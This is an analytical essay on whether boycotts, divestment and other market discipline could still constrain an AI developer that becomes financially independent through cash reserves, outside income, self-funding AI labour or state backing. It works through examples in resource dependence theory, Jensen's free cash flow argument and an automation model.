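# Whether customers and investors can still discipline an AI developer that no longer needs their money

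## How customers and investors hold a firm to account, and how an AI developer might escape them

Market discipline is the pressure on a firm's conduct that comes from customers and investors being able to leave. It does not require a law or a regulator. Customers who dislike what a company does can buy from someone else, shareholders can sell, and lenders can refuse to lend again. The prospect of this gives managers a reason to behave well. It works only if the firm needs, or at least wants, the money.

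Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence may put that assumption in doubt. A developer might one day hold so much cash, earn so much from the work of its own AI systems, or have such firm government backing that losing customers and investors would have little effect on what it does. No developer has fully reached that point, and it is unclear how far one could go or what would then still hold it to account.

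Much of the thinking about market discipline comes from the study of banks. In his speech *Market discipline and financial stability*, Crockett (2001), then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, used the term more broadly to cover every governance mechanism in a free-market economy short of direct government intervention. He was worried about reckless risk-taking, which lenders have a reason to punish because pulling out of a reckless bank protects their own money. Harm to outsiders is harder to discipline, because a company can injure people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders and remain a good supplier and a good investment. Customers or investors who leave in protest therefore usually give something up.

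### How leaving works

Exit means responding to a company's conduct by ending the relationship, as when a customer stops buying or an investor sells or refuses to provide new money. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) contrasts exit with voice, or engagement, in which investors stay and press the company to change.

Suppose a chatbot's subscribers pay $20 a month, and 4% of them cancel each month for ordinary reasons. At that rate of cancellation, called churn, the average subscriber stays 25 months and brings in $500. If the developer then does something that offends many subscribers and monthly churn settles at 8%, the average stay falls to 12.5 months and the revenue per subscriber to $250. If the company spends $300 on advertising for each new subscriber, it now loses money on the average recruit. Managers who want the revenue and understand why it is falling have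 a reason to respond, even if they don't share the subscribers' objection.

Managers often don't know why customers leave, and may put cancellations down to price or a rival's better product. Growth can also hide the departures altogether. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its prospectus for a first public sale of shares in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), it gave a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900, with those who had left counted at zero. If customers behind a fifth of the old spending had all gone, the others would have needed to spend a little over eleven times as much as before to produce the same rate. A rate like this doesn't show how many customers left or why.

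A boycott avoids this problem by organising customers to leave and publicly demanding that the firm change its conduct. *Exit vs. Voice*, a plain-language research summary by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), gives as examples the boycotts of English tea at the start of the American Revolution and of the Montgomery buses in the civil rights movement. It also reports that 38% of Americans were boycotting at least one company at the time of writing, which indicates how popular boycotts are but not how much revenue they moved. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was an attempt to use the same method on an AI company.

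Investors instead affect a firm's cost of capital, the return it must offer them to obtain their money. Suppose investors expect a firm to pay its owners $1 billion a year indefinitely. If they require a 10% annual return, they value the firm at $10 billion. If enough investors avoid the firm because of its conduct that the remaining buyers require 12.5%, its value falls to $8 billion. To raise $2 billion, the firm must then sell a quarter of itself instead of a fifth (counting the new money in both valuations). Managers who own shares lose money too, and the owners may consider replacing the managers.

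Divestment is selling, or refusing to buy, a firm's shares or debt because of its conduct. Selling existing shares is the weaker act because they pass to another investor and no cash leaves the firm. The sale affects the firm only through the price at which it could next issue shares. An investor who refuses to buy new shares withholds cash that the firm meant to spend. Crockett similarly distinguished raising the cost of funding from restricting its volume. He thought restriction was more effective, since borrowers may believe they can pass a higher cost on to others, but he warned that it may take effect too late.

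### The conditions for exit to work

Crockett listed four prerequisites for discipline in finance: lenders need information, the ability to process it, an incentive to act on it and a mechanism for acting. Lane's *Market Discipline* (1993) lists four conditions for markets to prevent unsustainable borrowing: open capital markets, available information on the borrower's existing debts, no expectation of a bailout, and a borrower that responds to market signals. For a firm's conduct in general, these lists come down to three conditions: customers or investors must know of the conduct, have somewhere else to go, and take away something the firm values when they leave.

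Information about firms is scarce in most industries. Crockett attributed the shortage to the economics of information, since whoever gathers it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, and to competition, which makes firms secretive. Customers can't see an AI developer's most consequential choices, such as which systems it trains and what it uses them for internally. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's prospectus revealed the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If Anthropic had gone ahead without the delay, customers might not have found out. Customers must also care enough to act, which can't be assumed when the harm falls on third parties.

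To discipline a developer, customers also need an alternative. A Reserve Bank of New Zealand speech on bank disclosure, published in part by interest.co.nz, lists a competitive environment among the things that let depositors and other investors exercise discipline. A person can switch chatbots in a few minutes, but a business that has built its own software around one developer's models has to rewrite and retest it. Crockett judged markets good at disciplining one institution relative to another but poor at dealing with risk that builds up across the whole system. For AI, this suggests customers can punish a developer for being worse than its rivals but can do little about a practice that every developer shares.

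The remaining condition is that the customers or investors who leave take something the firm values. Crockett's list omits this condition because he took for granted that a firm that loses its funding faces ruin. Lane came closer to stating it when he required a borrower that responds. A firm may be under a survival constraint, meaning that it must avoid running out of money, so losing enough customers or investors would end it. Or it may be able to survive without them but still face an opportunity cost of exit, which is the money it gives up when they leave. A rich firm usually minds losing a billion dollars, but it may not mind enough to change a policy its managers believe in.

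### Who holds the AI, and what it costs them

An AI holder is the company, or the people who control it, that decides how a highly capable AI system is built and used. "Highly capable" means good enough to do much of the work that firms would otherwise hire people to do. Subscribers to the system and pension funds with small stakes are not holders. Sometimes the holder is just a few founders, because they can overrule everyone else.

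Computing capacity is an AI developer's main cost. Developers need chips and data centres both to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Developers also compete for a small pool of researchers and engineers, and they pay for a great deal of electricity, either directly in their own data centres or as part of the price of rented capacity.

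AI developers fix much of their computing bill in advance through compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity in future years. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments stand while customers can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.) This ought to strengthen exit. A firm with revenue of 100 and costs of 95 makes a profit of 5. If customers who bring in a tenth of that revenue leave and costs stay the same, it loses 5. But their departure also frees computing capacity, which the developer can use for its own research. The value of that capacity depends on how useful the developer's AI has become to the developer itself.

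### Four routes to independence

The simplest way for an AI developer to stop needing outside money is to hold a large cash reserve. A firm's runway is how long its cash will last at its current rate of loss. For example, $120 billion lasts four years if the firm loses $30 billion a year. If customers leave and the losses double, it lasts two years, so losing customers shortens the runway even of a firm with a large reserve. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, though the commitments fall due over many years and some are conditional. A reserve mainly changes when investors have influence, because they have much less after they hand over the cash than before.

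Income from another business lasts longer. Alphabet, the parent of Google, develops the Gemini models and earns large sums from advertising. People who stop using Gemini in protest don't reduce that advertising revenue unless they also stop using Google's search engine. A developer with this kind of income still depends on customers, but their dealings with it may have nothing to do with AI, and a boycott can affect its survival only if it reaches them.

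The escape route specific to AI is self-funding AI labour, meaning AI systems whose work earns or saves their owner enough to pay for running and improving them. In the essay series The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue more generally that powerful actors now need ordinary people, because companies have to offer good pay to attract and keep talented staff, and they sell to people who have wages to spend. If AI replaces people in production, power could come to depend on land, capital, resources and control over AI, and the incentive to keep everyone else well off would weaken. Their argument is modelled on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to end up with worse institutions.

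Whether AI labour makes a developer less dependent on its customers depends on what the labour does. A system that writes software for paying clients is a product like any other, and the clients can leave. Dependence on them shrinks only if the system saves its owner a large expense, or if the buyers are themselves AI-run firms. The extreme case is a closed production loop, an economy in which AI-run firms supply one another and ordinary consumers' spending hardly matters. When Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan, he is instead referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A developer that managed this might save most of its research salaries, but someone would still have to pay for its chips and electricity.

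A government can replace the money that customers and investors withdraw, through loans, guarantees, purchases or a stake in the company. An organisation that expects to be rescued when it loses money has a soft budget constraint, and the expectation can change its conduct before the state has paid anything. This is why Lane required that nobody anticipate a bailout. Crockett argued that badly designed safety nets keep the gains private, spread the losses over the public and weaken people's incentive to gather information. The New Zealand speech likewise lists the absence of deposit insurance among the reasons for people to monitor their banks. State backing therefore damages two conditions for discipline, because departing customers and investors take away less that matters and fewer people bother to watch. But a government that pays can attach terms, so accountability may survive in a political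 form that customers and investors do not control.

### Control is a separate matter

Shareholders can also press a company by voting its managers out. Many founders have prevented this with multi-class shares, which carry unequal votes and let some owners keep control with a minority of the capital. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special Class F share, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also has a role in governing the company.

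Such an arrangement prevents the removal of managers but supplies no money. A founder whom nobody can outvote still has to meet payroll, and votes do not help with that if investors refuse new money and customers leave. Conversely, the owners of a firm with plenty of cash and one vote per share can still dismiss its chief executive. Protected control removes voice and the four routes to independence weaken exit, so an AI holder with both would be hard for any customer or investor to discipline.

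### Evidence about a situation that has not fully happened

Company accounts come closest to measuring directly how much a firm depends on its customers and investors. They show how much money came from each and how much the firm has promised to pay, and lawyers and auditors vouch for many of the figures. But accounts go out of date quickly in this industry. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier. A firm's reliance on customers today is also weak evidence of how much it will rely on them once its AI can do far more.

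Studies of boycotts and divestment record what happened when customers and investors left. Most of the firms studied needed them, so the studies measure exit under fairly favourable conditions. If organised exit seldom changes the conduct of a firm that needs the money, it is unlikely to do better against one that does not. Even if such exit often works, the studies do not show whether it would still work once a firm no longer needed the money.

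Measurements of AI labour can estimate what a task costs when a machine does it and when a person does it. Showing that a company could fund itself also requires knowing, among other things, who buys the output and what the computing costs at full scale. Real examples of independence come from governments that live on oil income instead of taxes, and from enterprises that a state keeps solvent. But an oil state controls a territory and a police force, which no AI developer does, and oil does not need replacing with a better version every few months. Drago and Laine, who use the oil comparison in The Intelligence Curse, themselves caution that an incentive for society to move in some direction does not mean it certainly will.

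There is no record of a firm that doesn't need customers, but researchers can assume one, in a formal model or an argument about a fully automated economy, and work out what follows. Their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions. In the model by Broccardo and colleagues, for example, some investors care about the harm companies do to others, and the effect of exit depends heavily on how many care and how much. A theorem can't establish how much investors in AI developers care.

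## Formal reasoning: when does leaving still hurt a firm?

Managers whose customers are leaving in protest have to work out whether the firm can still pay its bills and whether the lost money matters more to them than the conduct that drove the customers away. The ideas behind both questions come from sociology and corporate finance and are older than the AI industry.

### Power as the other side's dependence

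Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship and objected to calling people or groups powerful without saying over whom. In his definition, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something B can help provide, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, which he set equal to A's dependence on B. Customers' power over an AI holder therefore equals the holder's dependence on them.

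Emerson gave the example of two children who have only each other to play with, so neither can dictate the game. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends just one of them. He predicted that the child with two playmates would slowly come to dominate the child with one, although neither had become stronger or cleverer. A developer that finds a second source of income is like the child with the new friend. Its customers lose power over it even if nothing about them has changed.

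In Emerson's account, the weaker party can restore the balance in four ways: by wanting less of what the stronger party offers, finding it elsewhere, making the stronger party want more from the relationship, or cutting off the stronger party's alternatives. Customers who learn to do without a chatbot, or switch to a rival, depend less on the developer, but this doesn't make their leaving hurt it. To gain power over the developer, they have to change what it wants or what else it can get. Emerson's main example of increasing someone's wants was status, which is easy to give and which many people value highly. A founder with no use for more revenue may still want to be admired. Emerson's example of cutting off alternatives was organised labour. A boycott works similarly, because a developer can replace one subscriber far more easily than a fifth of them at once.

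The theory's weakness is that it gives the direction of effects but not their size. Emerson called the exact way in which wanting and availability combine an empirical question, so his definitions can't show how much outside income it takes to offset a strong desire for more. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of later work that builds on Emerson's, Nienhüser (2008) partly accepts the criticism that people's interests and alternatives are socially constructed, and points out that one side can gain power by persuading the other side that the latter has little to offer. A developer that convinced its customers that it didn't need them might therefore deter a boycott that would have hurt it badly.

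### Resources a firm can't do without

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik extended this reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding statement of resource dependence theory. They argued that organisations tend to respond to whoever controls the resources they need. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, add that managers in this account want both the organisation's survival and autonomy for themselves. Managers therefore deliberately seek independence by finding second suppliers, forming alliances, buying other companies or growing too big to fail. A firm facing a boycott can thus give in, accept the losses, or spend money to become less dependent on those customers.

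According to Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Pfeffer and Salancik traced dependence to three things: how important the resource is, whether the outsider has discretion over it, and how few alternatives there are. An electricity company supplies something vital but can't simply refuse to sell, so it has little power over its customers' conduct. Discretion matters for AI developers too. A subscriber can cancel next month, while a business with a three-year contract may have to wait, and a shareholder who has already paid for new shares can't ask for the money back.

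Importance has two parts. Relative magnitude is the exchange's share of a firm's total inputs or sales, and criticality is whether the firm could carry on without the exchange. Nienhüser notes that a resource can make up a tiny share of costs and still be critical. The converse is more relevant here, since customers can account for a large share of a firm's sales without being critical to it. A firm that wants its customers' money but does not need it is in roughly this position, because losing them would be expensive but the firm would survive.

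There is some direct evidence that dependence affects conduct towards third parties. Among the studies that Nienhüser reviews, Salancik (1979) found that firms relying more on government work were more likely to meet government demands for equal rights, and Pfeffer (1972) found that sellers were more willing to meet a buyer's demands when that buyer accounted for more of their turnover. But Nienhüser also reports that effects across this literature are often very weak, that strict tests against rival theories are scarce, and that researchers and journals have little interest in publishing failures.

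Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) made the best-known objection to the theory in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, calling it "more of an appealing metaphor" than a basis for testable research. They blamed its ambiguities and proposed separating power imbalance from mutual dependence. A start-up and its only customer may depend on each other equally and heavily, while a supermarket and a passing shopper may depend on each other equally but only slightly. Neither pair has an imbalance, yet in the first pair each side could ruin the other. As businesses build AI into their work, they may come to depend more on a developer while it depends less on them, and a single measure of "interdependence" could stay flat.

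Nienhüser observes that Pfeffer and Salancik described many ways a firm can respond to outside pressure but gave no systematic account of when it would comply and when it would resist. A little arithmetic can partly fill this gap for the narrow case of customers leaving over a firm's conduct.

### Running out of money

Take an invented developer, with all figures in billions of dollars. Customers pay it 50 a year, of which it has 30 left after the cost of serving them. Its fixed outlays on things like research and salaries are 40 a year, so it loses 10. Its runway is its cash divided by its annual loss:

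runway = C / L, where L = F − M − Y

C is cash in hand, F is fixed outlays, M is revenue from customers minus the cost of serving them, and Y is all other income. When the loss L is zero or negative, the firm never runs out of cash.

If a fifth of the customers leave in protest, M falls from 30 to 24 and the annual loss rises from 10 to 16.

| Firm | Annual result before | Annual result after | Runway before | Runway after |
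|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash of 100, no other income | −10 | −16 | 10 years | 6.25 years |
| Cash of 20, no other income | −10 | −16 | 2 years | 1.25 years |
| Other income of 40 a year | +30 | +24 | unlimited | unlimited |

The two loss-making firms lose the same proportion of their runway, 37.5%, because the amount of cash cancels out. Cash still matters, though, since under the survival constraint exit threatens a firm if it makes the runway shorter than the wait for its next funding. If both firms expect to raise money in eighteen months, the one with 20 in cash would now run out three months early, so its managers have to act. The one with 100 would still have enough cash to last years beyond that date.

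An AI holder might instead be waiting for its own systems to earn or save enough to cover its costs. If the managers expect this in four years and the firm loses 16 a year, it needs 64 in cash to get there. A firm with 100 can therefore disregard the threat to its survival today, even though it is nowhere near independent. The survival constraint can stop working long before independence arrives, provided that the managers believe independence is coming and have the cash to wait, though they may be wrong about the date.

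### Minding the loss

The firm with 40 a year of other income will never run out of money, but when a fifth of its customers leave it still gives up 6 a year. Whether its managers change course depends on what else is at stake. Let B be the value the holder puts on the disputed conduct and v how much the holder values money, with 1 for someone who has a good use for every extra dollar and 0 for someone who has none. The firm concedes when

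v × (money lost each year) > B

If the conduct is worth 4 a year and customers leaving would lose the firm 6, a firm whose holder values money fully concedes. If the holder values money at half, the loss counts as 3 and the firm carries on. The firm's choice changes when v, the weight the holder gives to money, is two-thirds. The firm is equally solvent in both cases, so a firm that needs no revenue may still want it enough to give way. A firm is indifferent to its customers only if it is solvent without them and also has little use for what they pay.

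Political science has a similar rule. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) uses a game in which a government has taken something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives way only if the citizen could credibly leave and the citizen's loyalty is worth more to it than what it took. In the invented example, the customers' loyalty is worth 1.5 times as much to the holder as the conduct when the holder values money fully, and 0.75 times as much when the holder values it at half. The game also shows that a customer who would stay regardless has no power, even over a firm that is desperate for revenue.

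The value of v matters less when the firm does the disputed thing for money. Suppose the conduct is worth 4 because it brings in 4 a year of other business. A holder who cares half as much about money also cares half as much about that business, so the comparison becomes 3 against 2 and the firm still concedes. Caring less about money changes the answer only when the holder values the conduct for another reason, such as scientific ambition, political conviction or a wish to be first to build a more powerful system. Customers may therefore keep their leverage for longer over a developer driven by profit than over one driven by these other aims.

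In deciding whether to concede, a firm should count only the revenue that would come back. If only half of the departed customers would return, conceding recovers 3 a year, which is less than the 4 the conduct is worth, even to a holder who values money fully. According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik also warned that compliance invites further demands, since others take it as a sign that pressure works. If the managers put the cost of that precedent at 3 a year, the total cost of conceding is 7, and they should refuse even if every customer would return, which would recover only 6.

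Computing capacity complicates both rules. The calculation so far assumes that the firm stops paying to serve the customers who leave. Under compute commitments it goes on paying, so its cash position worsens by the full 10 of lost revenue. With no other income, it then loses 20 a year, and cash of 100 lasts five years. But if using the freed chips for its own research is worth 4 a year to the firm, its net loss from the departure is 6, as before. If the research is worth 10 or more, the holder doesn't mind the customers leaving, though their departure may still bankrupt the firm. This is a real possibility for a developer whose AI becomes good at research before it earns enough to cover the firm's costs.

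For a developer in a race, v is probably high, since more money buys more chips and the developer can nearly always use more. It would fall if the holder had bought everything useful or if suppliers had sold out. The stronger party also has a commercial reason to treat weaker partners decently. Piskorski et al. argue that when two parties depend heavily on each other, an increase in one side's relative power can leave it worse off, because the partners trade less often and it ends up with a larger share of a much smaller total. They support this with profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992. Gulati and Sytch (2007) likewise found that manufacturers with a dependence advantage over their suppliers performed worse. Both findings describe parties that still gained a lot from trading with each other, and a self-sufficient AI holder might give up those gains.

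### What spare cash does to managers

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, analysed a further problem with investors' hold over ordinary companies. He defines free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would like managers to pay this out, but managers would often rather keep it. Keeping it increases the resources they control and lets the firm fund projects without going back to the capital markets, where investors would scrutinise it.

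He pointed to Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American companies. Donaldson concluded that their managers were driven by "corporate wealth", meaning the purchasing power at their disposal, and were not simply maximising the value of the firm. Managers like these still want money long after their firm is safe. This suggests that v stays well above zero in established companies, though twelve firms from an earlier era are weak evidence of what an AI founder wants.

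The oil industry was Jensen's main case. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept spending on exploration although the average return was below the cost of capital, and Mobil and Exxon bought retailing and office equipment businesses that did badly. By one set of estimates, the resulting discoveries were worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent on exploration. The companies didn't need investors' money, and for some years investors couldn't stop them.

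The takeover market eventually disciplined these companies. Outsiders bought some of them or threatened to, and managers cut spending, borrowed heavily and returned cash to shareholders. The managers had enough cash that they didn't need to ask for money, but shareholders could still sell the whole company to somebody else. An AI founder whom nobody can outvote would be free of that threat as well.

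Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency theory, which covers conflicts between managers and owners, the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. Part of Jensen's 1986 evidence was the high prices investors paid to take companies private with borrowed money, but he acknowledged Lowenstein's argument that tax savings explain much of the gain. A bigger objection here is that Jensen was concerned with managers who waste shareholders' money, whereas harming outsiders may be very profitable. Investors who regained control of a cash-rich developer might stop it from building a lavish headquarters but leave a dangerous, lucrative product alone.

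He also stated a limit to his theory. Fast-growing firms with many profitable projects have no free cash flow and must keep going back to investors, who reassess the firm each time. Many AI developers have been in that position, and outsiders can set conditions whenever they raise money. The theory starts to apply to them when their income exceeds what they plan to spend, which could be a long way off given how much the industry plans to spend.

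### Promises made before independence

Customers and investors have the most leverage while a developer still needs them, but the conduct they fear may come later, when its systems are more capable. They can use their leverage early to obtain a promise, but the developer will decide later, under the conditions that hold then, whether to keep it.

Suppose the invented developer, with 20 in cash, promises its backers never to use its AI in a certain way. Five years later it has outside income of 40 a year, and its founder counts each unit of money as half. Breaking the promise would be worth 4 a year to the founder and would drive away customers who contribute 6, which the founder counts as 3. By the rule above, the founder breaks the promise, even if it was sincere when made. The promise could also fail with v unchanged, if a more capable system made the forbidden use worth 40 instead of 4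 or if different people took charge.

Backers who see this coming will pay little for the promise today, so even a founder who means to keep it can't raise much money on it. Such founders therefore have a reason to make it binding, and Jensen described a financial version of this. Announcing a permanently higher dividend is a weak promise, because managers can cut the dividend later. If they instead issue debt and hand the proceeds to shareholders, lenders gain the right to take the firm to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay.

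Debt of this kind can make a rich firm dependent on its customers again. The invented developer with 40 a year of outside income has a surplus of 30. If it owes lenders 28 a year, it has 2 left, and when a fifth of its customers leave it starts losing 4 a year. With 20 in cash, it can now last five years without those customers, where before it could last indefinitely. This works only if the firm doesn't keep the borrowed money, and a firm that grows fast enough can escape the dependence by paying off the loan. Debt may also make the firm less safe, because a company struggling to meet its interest payments may cut spending on precautions first.

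Backers could instead write a financial penalty into a contract, but the less a founder values money, the less the penalty deters them. Suppose a founder values money at half its face value, and some conduct is worth 4 a year to them. If no customers would leave over it, the penalty has to be more than 8 a year to deter the founder. If customers contributing 6 a year would leave, a penalty of just over 2 a year is enough. No financial penalty can deter a founder who doesn't value money at all.

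Once a firm no longer needs money, the penalty has to take away something the founder still wants, such as votes or computing capacity. The founder's shares could lose their votes if the firm breaks its promise, or a trustee could gain the power to replace the board. Somebody has to be willing and able to use that power, and a trust like Anthropic's, which Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can overrule, may not be able to. A supplier of computing capacity could also impose a penalty, since a developer that rents its chips depends on their owner. But a long-term commitment normally binds the supplier too, so it can't refuse to sell, just like the electricity company.

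Investors can also pay in instalments. A backer who promises 60 and pays 10 a year keeps some influence for six years. The influence ends with the last payment, so instalments help only if the dangerous period ends before then, or if backers can tell when that period has passed.

Some promises may hold because whoever made them still depends on other people. An autocrat has to keep his word to the officers and officials who could desert him, and a developer that broke a solemn pledge might lose engineers it couldn't replace. Self-funding AI labour would weaken this check as well, if it could do the engineers' work.

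A law doesn't depend on the developer wanting money, because a court can order a company to stop and can punish directors who refuse. Customers and investors could use their leverage while they have it to get a developer to support such a law, or at least not to oppose it. They would then rely on the government to enforce the law, and the government may be reluctant to do so if it has come to depend on the company's systems or expects to rescue the company if it fails.

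## The argument that full automation ends dependence on consumers, and the replies

A founder with outside income and little use for more money can ignore a boycott that would bankrupt an ordinary company. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine describe how a whole economy might come to work this way. They compare artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can, with coal and oil. They argue that AGI, like oil, will take immense capital to exploit, end up in a few hands, and bring its owners money without much help from the rest of the population.

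### The argument step by step

Drago and Laine don't number their premises. Put in order, their reasoning has five steps:

1. AI systems and robots come to do almost all work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Companies then earn their income from AI instead of from people's work, and governments live on taxes from those companies.
3. Powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring them money, and people can threaten their hold on power.
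4. Once people bring in no money, these organisations stop investing in them. Firms stop hiring, governments cut schools and welfare, and most people lose the income they used to spend.
5. The owners of AI, land, energy, chips and robots still want things, and can get them from one another. Much of the economy could therefore run in "loops that avoid human consumers entirely".

Drago and Laine present this as the default course of events, which good institutions could change. Most of the essay is about why organisations would stop investing in people. Its examples are schools, welfare, salaries, and the free meals and laundry that technology firms use to attract engineers. They write much less about people as buyers. They think companies might rely on people as consumers for a short time, until most businesses that serve the public fade away because the public has lost its economic power.

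A firm can stop needing workers long before it stops needing customers, so the argument does not yet reach boycotts or share prices. To get that far, one has to add three claims about the AI holder:

- None of its remaining buyers would leave over its conduct, or it could easily replace those who did.
- It needs no new money from investors, and the people who control it don't mind their shares losing value.
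- No supplier it relies on would cut it off over its conduct.

If any of these is false, somebody can still discipline the holder by leaving, even in an economy that employs almost nobody.

In Drago and Laine's economy, consumers would also lose influence because most people would have no money to withhold, even though the developer may want it as much as ever. A cash reserve instead reduces the developer's need for customers' money. Most people would lose their influence as investors too, because without wages they would save nothing and might have to sell any shares they own. Only those who live off capital would still have much to withdraw.

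### Would people lose the money they spend?

The prediction that people will lose their income assumes that AI replaces nearly all human work, including physical work. Drago and Laine accept that people may keep manual jobs until robots improve. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), expects this period to matter a great deal, because once thinking is abundant, the manual workers, factories and raw materials needed to make use of it will be scarce. He imagines AI systems built in America instructing workers in Germany on how to use existing German machines to make better robots. During this period, many people would still earn wages and could take their business elsewhere.

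Another common reply is that customers will always want people to do some jobs. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but their preference alone would not fund a school, and the organisations with the money would have no reason to fund one. This answer holds only if parents have already lost their income and their influence over the government, so it can't be evidence that they will.

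Companies that sell to the public have a reason to resist automation, because the workers they lay off are also lost customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a formal model to test whether this would stop companies from automating, and concludes that it would not.

In the model, N identical firms employ people at a wage w. A firm can hand a task to AI at a lower cost c, which saves it s = w − c, though each further task is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend part of their wages on what the firms sell, and in the basic version owners spend nothing on it. A worker who loses a job recovers some of the lost wage through new work or benefits. The spending that disappears for each automated task is

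ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where λ is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' goods and η is the share of the lost wage they recover. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving. But all the firms sell at one price and divide the market equally, so it bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending, and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates a larger share of its tasks than would be best for the firms as a group:

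share each firm chooses = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that is best for all firms together = (s − ℓ) / k

Here k measures how quickly automation gets harder. In the paper's illustrative example, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30 per task, workers spend half their income on the firms' goods, and they recover 30% of lost wages. Each automated task therefore saves 0.70 and reduces spending by 0.35. If there are seven firms and k is 1, each automates 65% of its tasks, when 35% would be best for the group. By the paper's formula, 65% automation raises profit by only about 0.016 per task position over no automation, while 35% would raise it by about 0.061. A single firm with no rivals would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss in spending. More productive AI widens the gap, since every firm hopes to take sales from the others and the gains cancel out.

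Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then tested policies against this one problem.

| Policy | Does it stop the excess automation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | No | It adds a fixed sum to spending, so automating one more task pays as well as before |
| Tax on profits | No | It takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same |
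| Voluntary agreement among firms | No | Each firm gains by breaking it |
| Retraining | Partly | It raises the share of lost wages that workers recover |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Partly | Workers spend only some of that money on the firms' goods |
| Tax on each automated task | Yes | Each firm pays for the loss it causes the others |

In the example, the tax that works is 0.30 per automated task. Basic income does not slow automation in the model, but it would provide some market discipline, because people who receive it could take their money elsewhere.

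In the model, firms' shared dependence on consumers doesn't stop them from ruining those consumers, because each firm bears only part of the damage it does. By contrast, a firm loses the whole sale when a boycott sends a customer to a rival. This is an inference from the model's logic, not one of its results, because customers in the model don't choose between firms. If so, consumers could still influence particular conduct by individual firms while failing to stop a general loss of wages that would eventually end that influence.

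The firms in the model buy AI rather than develop it. If the 0.30 per task goes to an AI developer, its sales nearly double when firms automate 65% of their tasks instead of 35%, so it gains from the race at first, whatever happens to consumers later. The model covers one industry in one period, and according to the paper, layoffs have not yet been large and fast enough for the effect to show clearly. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little instead of too much.

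When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also let owners spend, the excess automation disappears only if owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits on the firms' goods, which is half in the example. If the lost spending exceeds the saving, owners could not make up for it even by spending all their profits. Drago and Laine's closed production loop needs similar spending on a much larger scale, with owners and firms buying what wage earners no longer can.

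### Who would buy from whom

An AI holder has to sell something to pay for chips, electricity, land and equipment, but the buyers need not be people who live on wages. This is a reply to the natural objection that an economy without consumers would have nobody to buy its products.

An AI holder could, for example, buy chips for 60 a year and electricity for 30, and sell AI services to the chip maker for 40 and to the power company for 20. It would then be 30 short. If its suppliers had no other costs, the chip maker would have 20 left over and the power company 10. If their owners spent all of this on things the holder's AI makes for them, such as a private space programme, the holder would take in 90 and pay out 90 without selling anything to wage earners. If the owners hoarded the money instead, the holder would lose 30 a year, as it would if a boycott cut its sales by 30.

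Drago and Laine expect trade of this kind. In their account, the café chain and the marketing firm become irrelevant, while the landlord and the energy company earn more than ever. They say this production would serve the owners' own goals. Some may want to colonise Mars, others to live for pleasure, and all of them will want to secure their position. This answer is coherent and refutes the claim that an economy without mass consumption is impossible, but it does not show that the economy is heading towards one. Drago and Laine themselves say that much of the economy could run this way only "in the limit".

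Short of that limit, ordinary consumers keep some indirect influence. A bank that buys AI services still earns its money from people with accounts and mortgages, and they can press it to change supplier. This pressure is weaker than a direct boycott because few of the bank's customers will know or care whose model it uses. It disappears only when the firms that buy AI services and those firms' own customers are all run by AI.

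### Whether AI would earn its holder a surplus

The comparison with oil depends on AI earning rents, meaning income well above the cost of providing it. Competition could prevent that. Suppose a job costs $20 when a person does it and $2 in computing when AI does it. A sole supplier can charge almost $20 and keep almost $18. Two equally good suppliers will undercut each other until the price is close to $2, and nearly all the benefit goes to the firms that buy. The developers then have almost no surplus and still depend on revenue from their customers.

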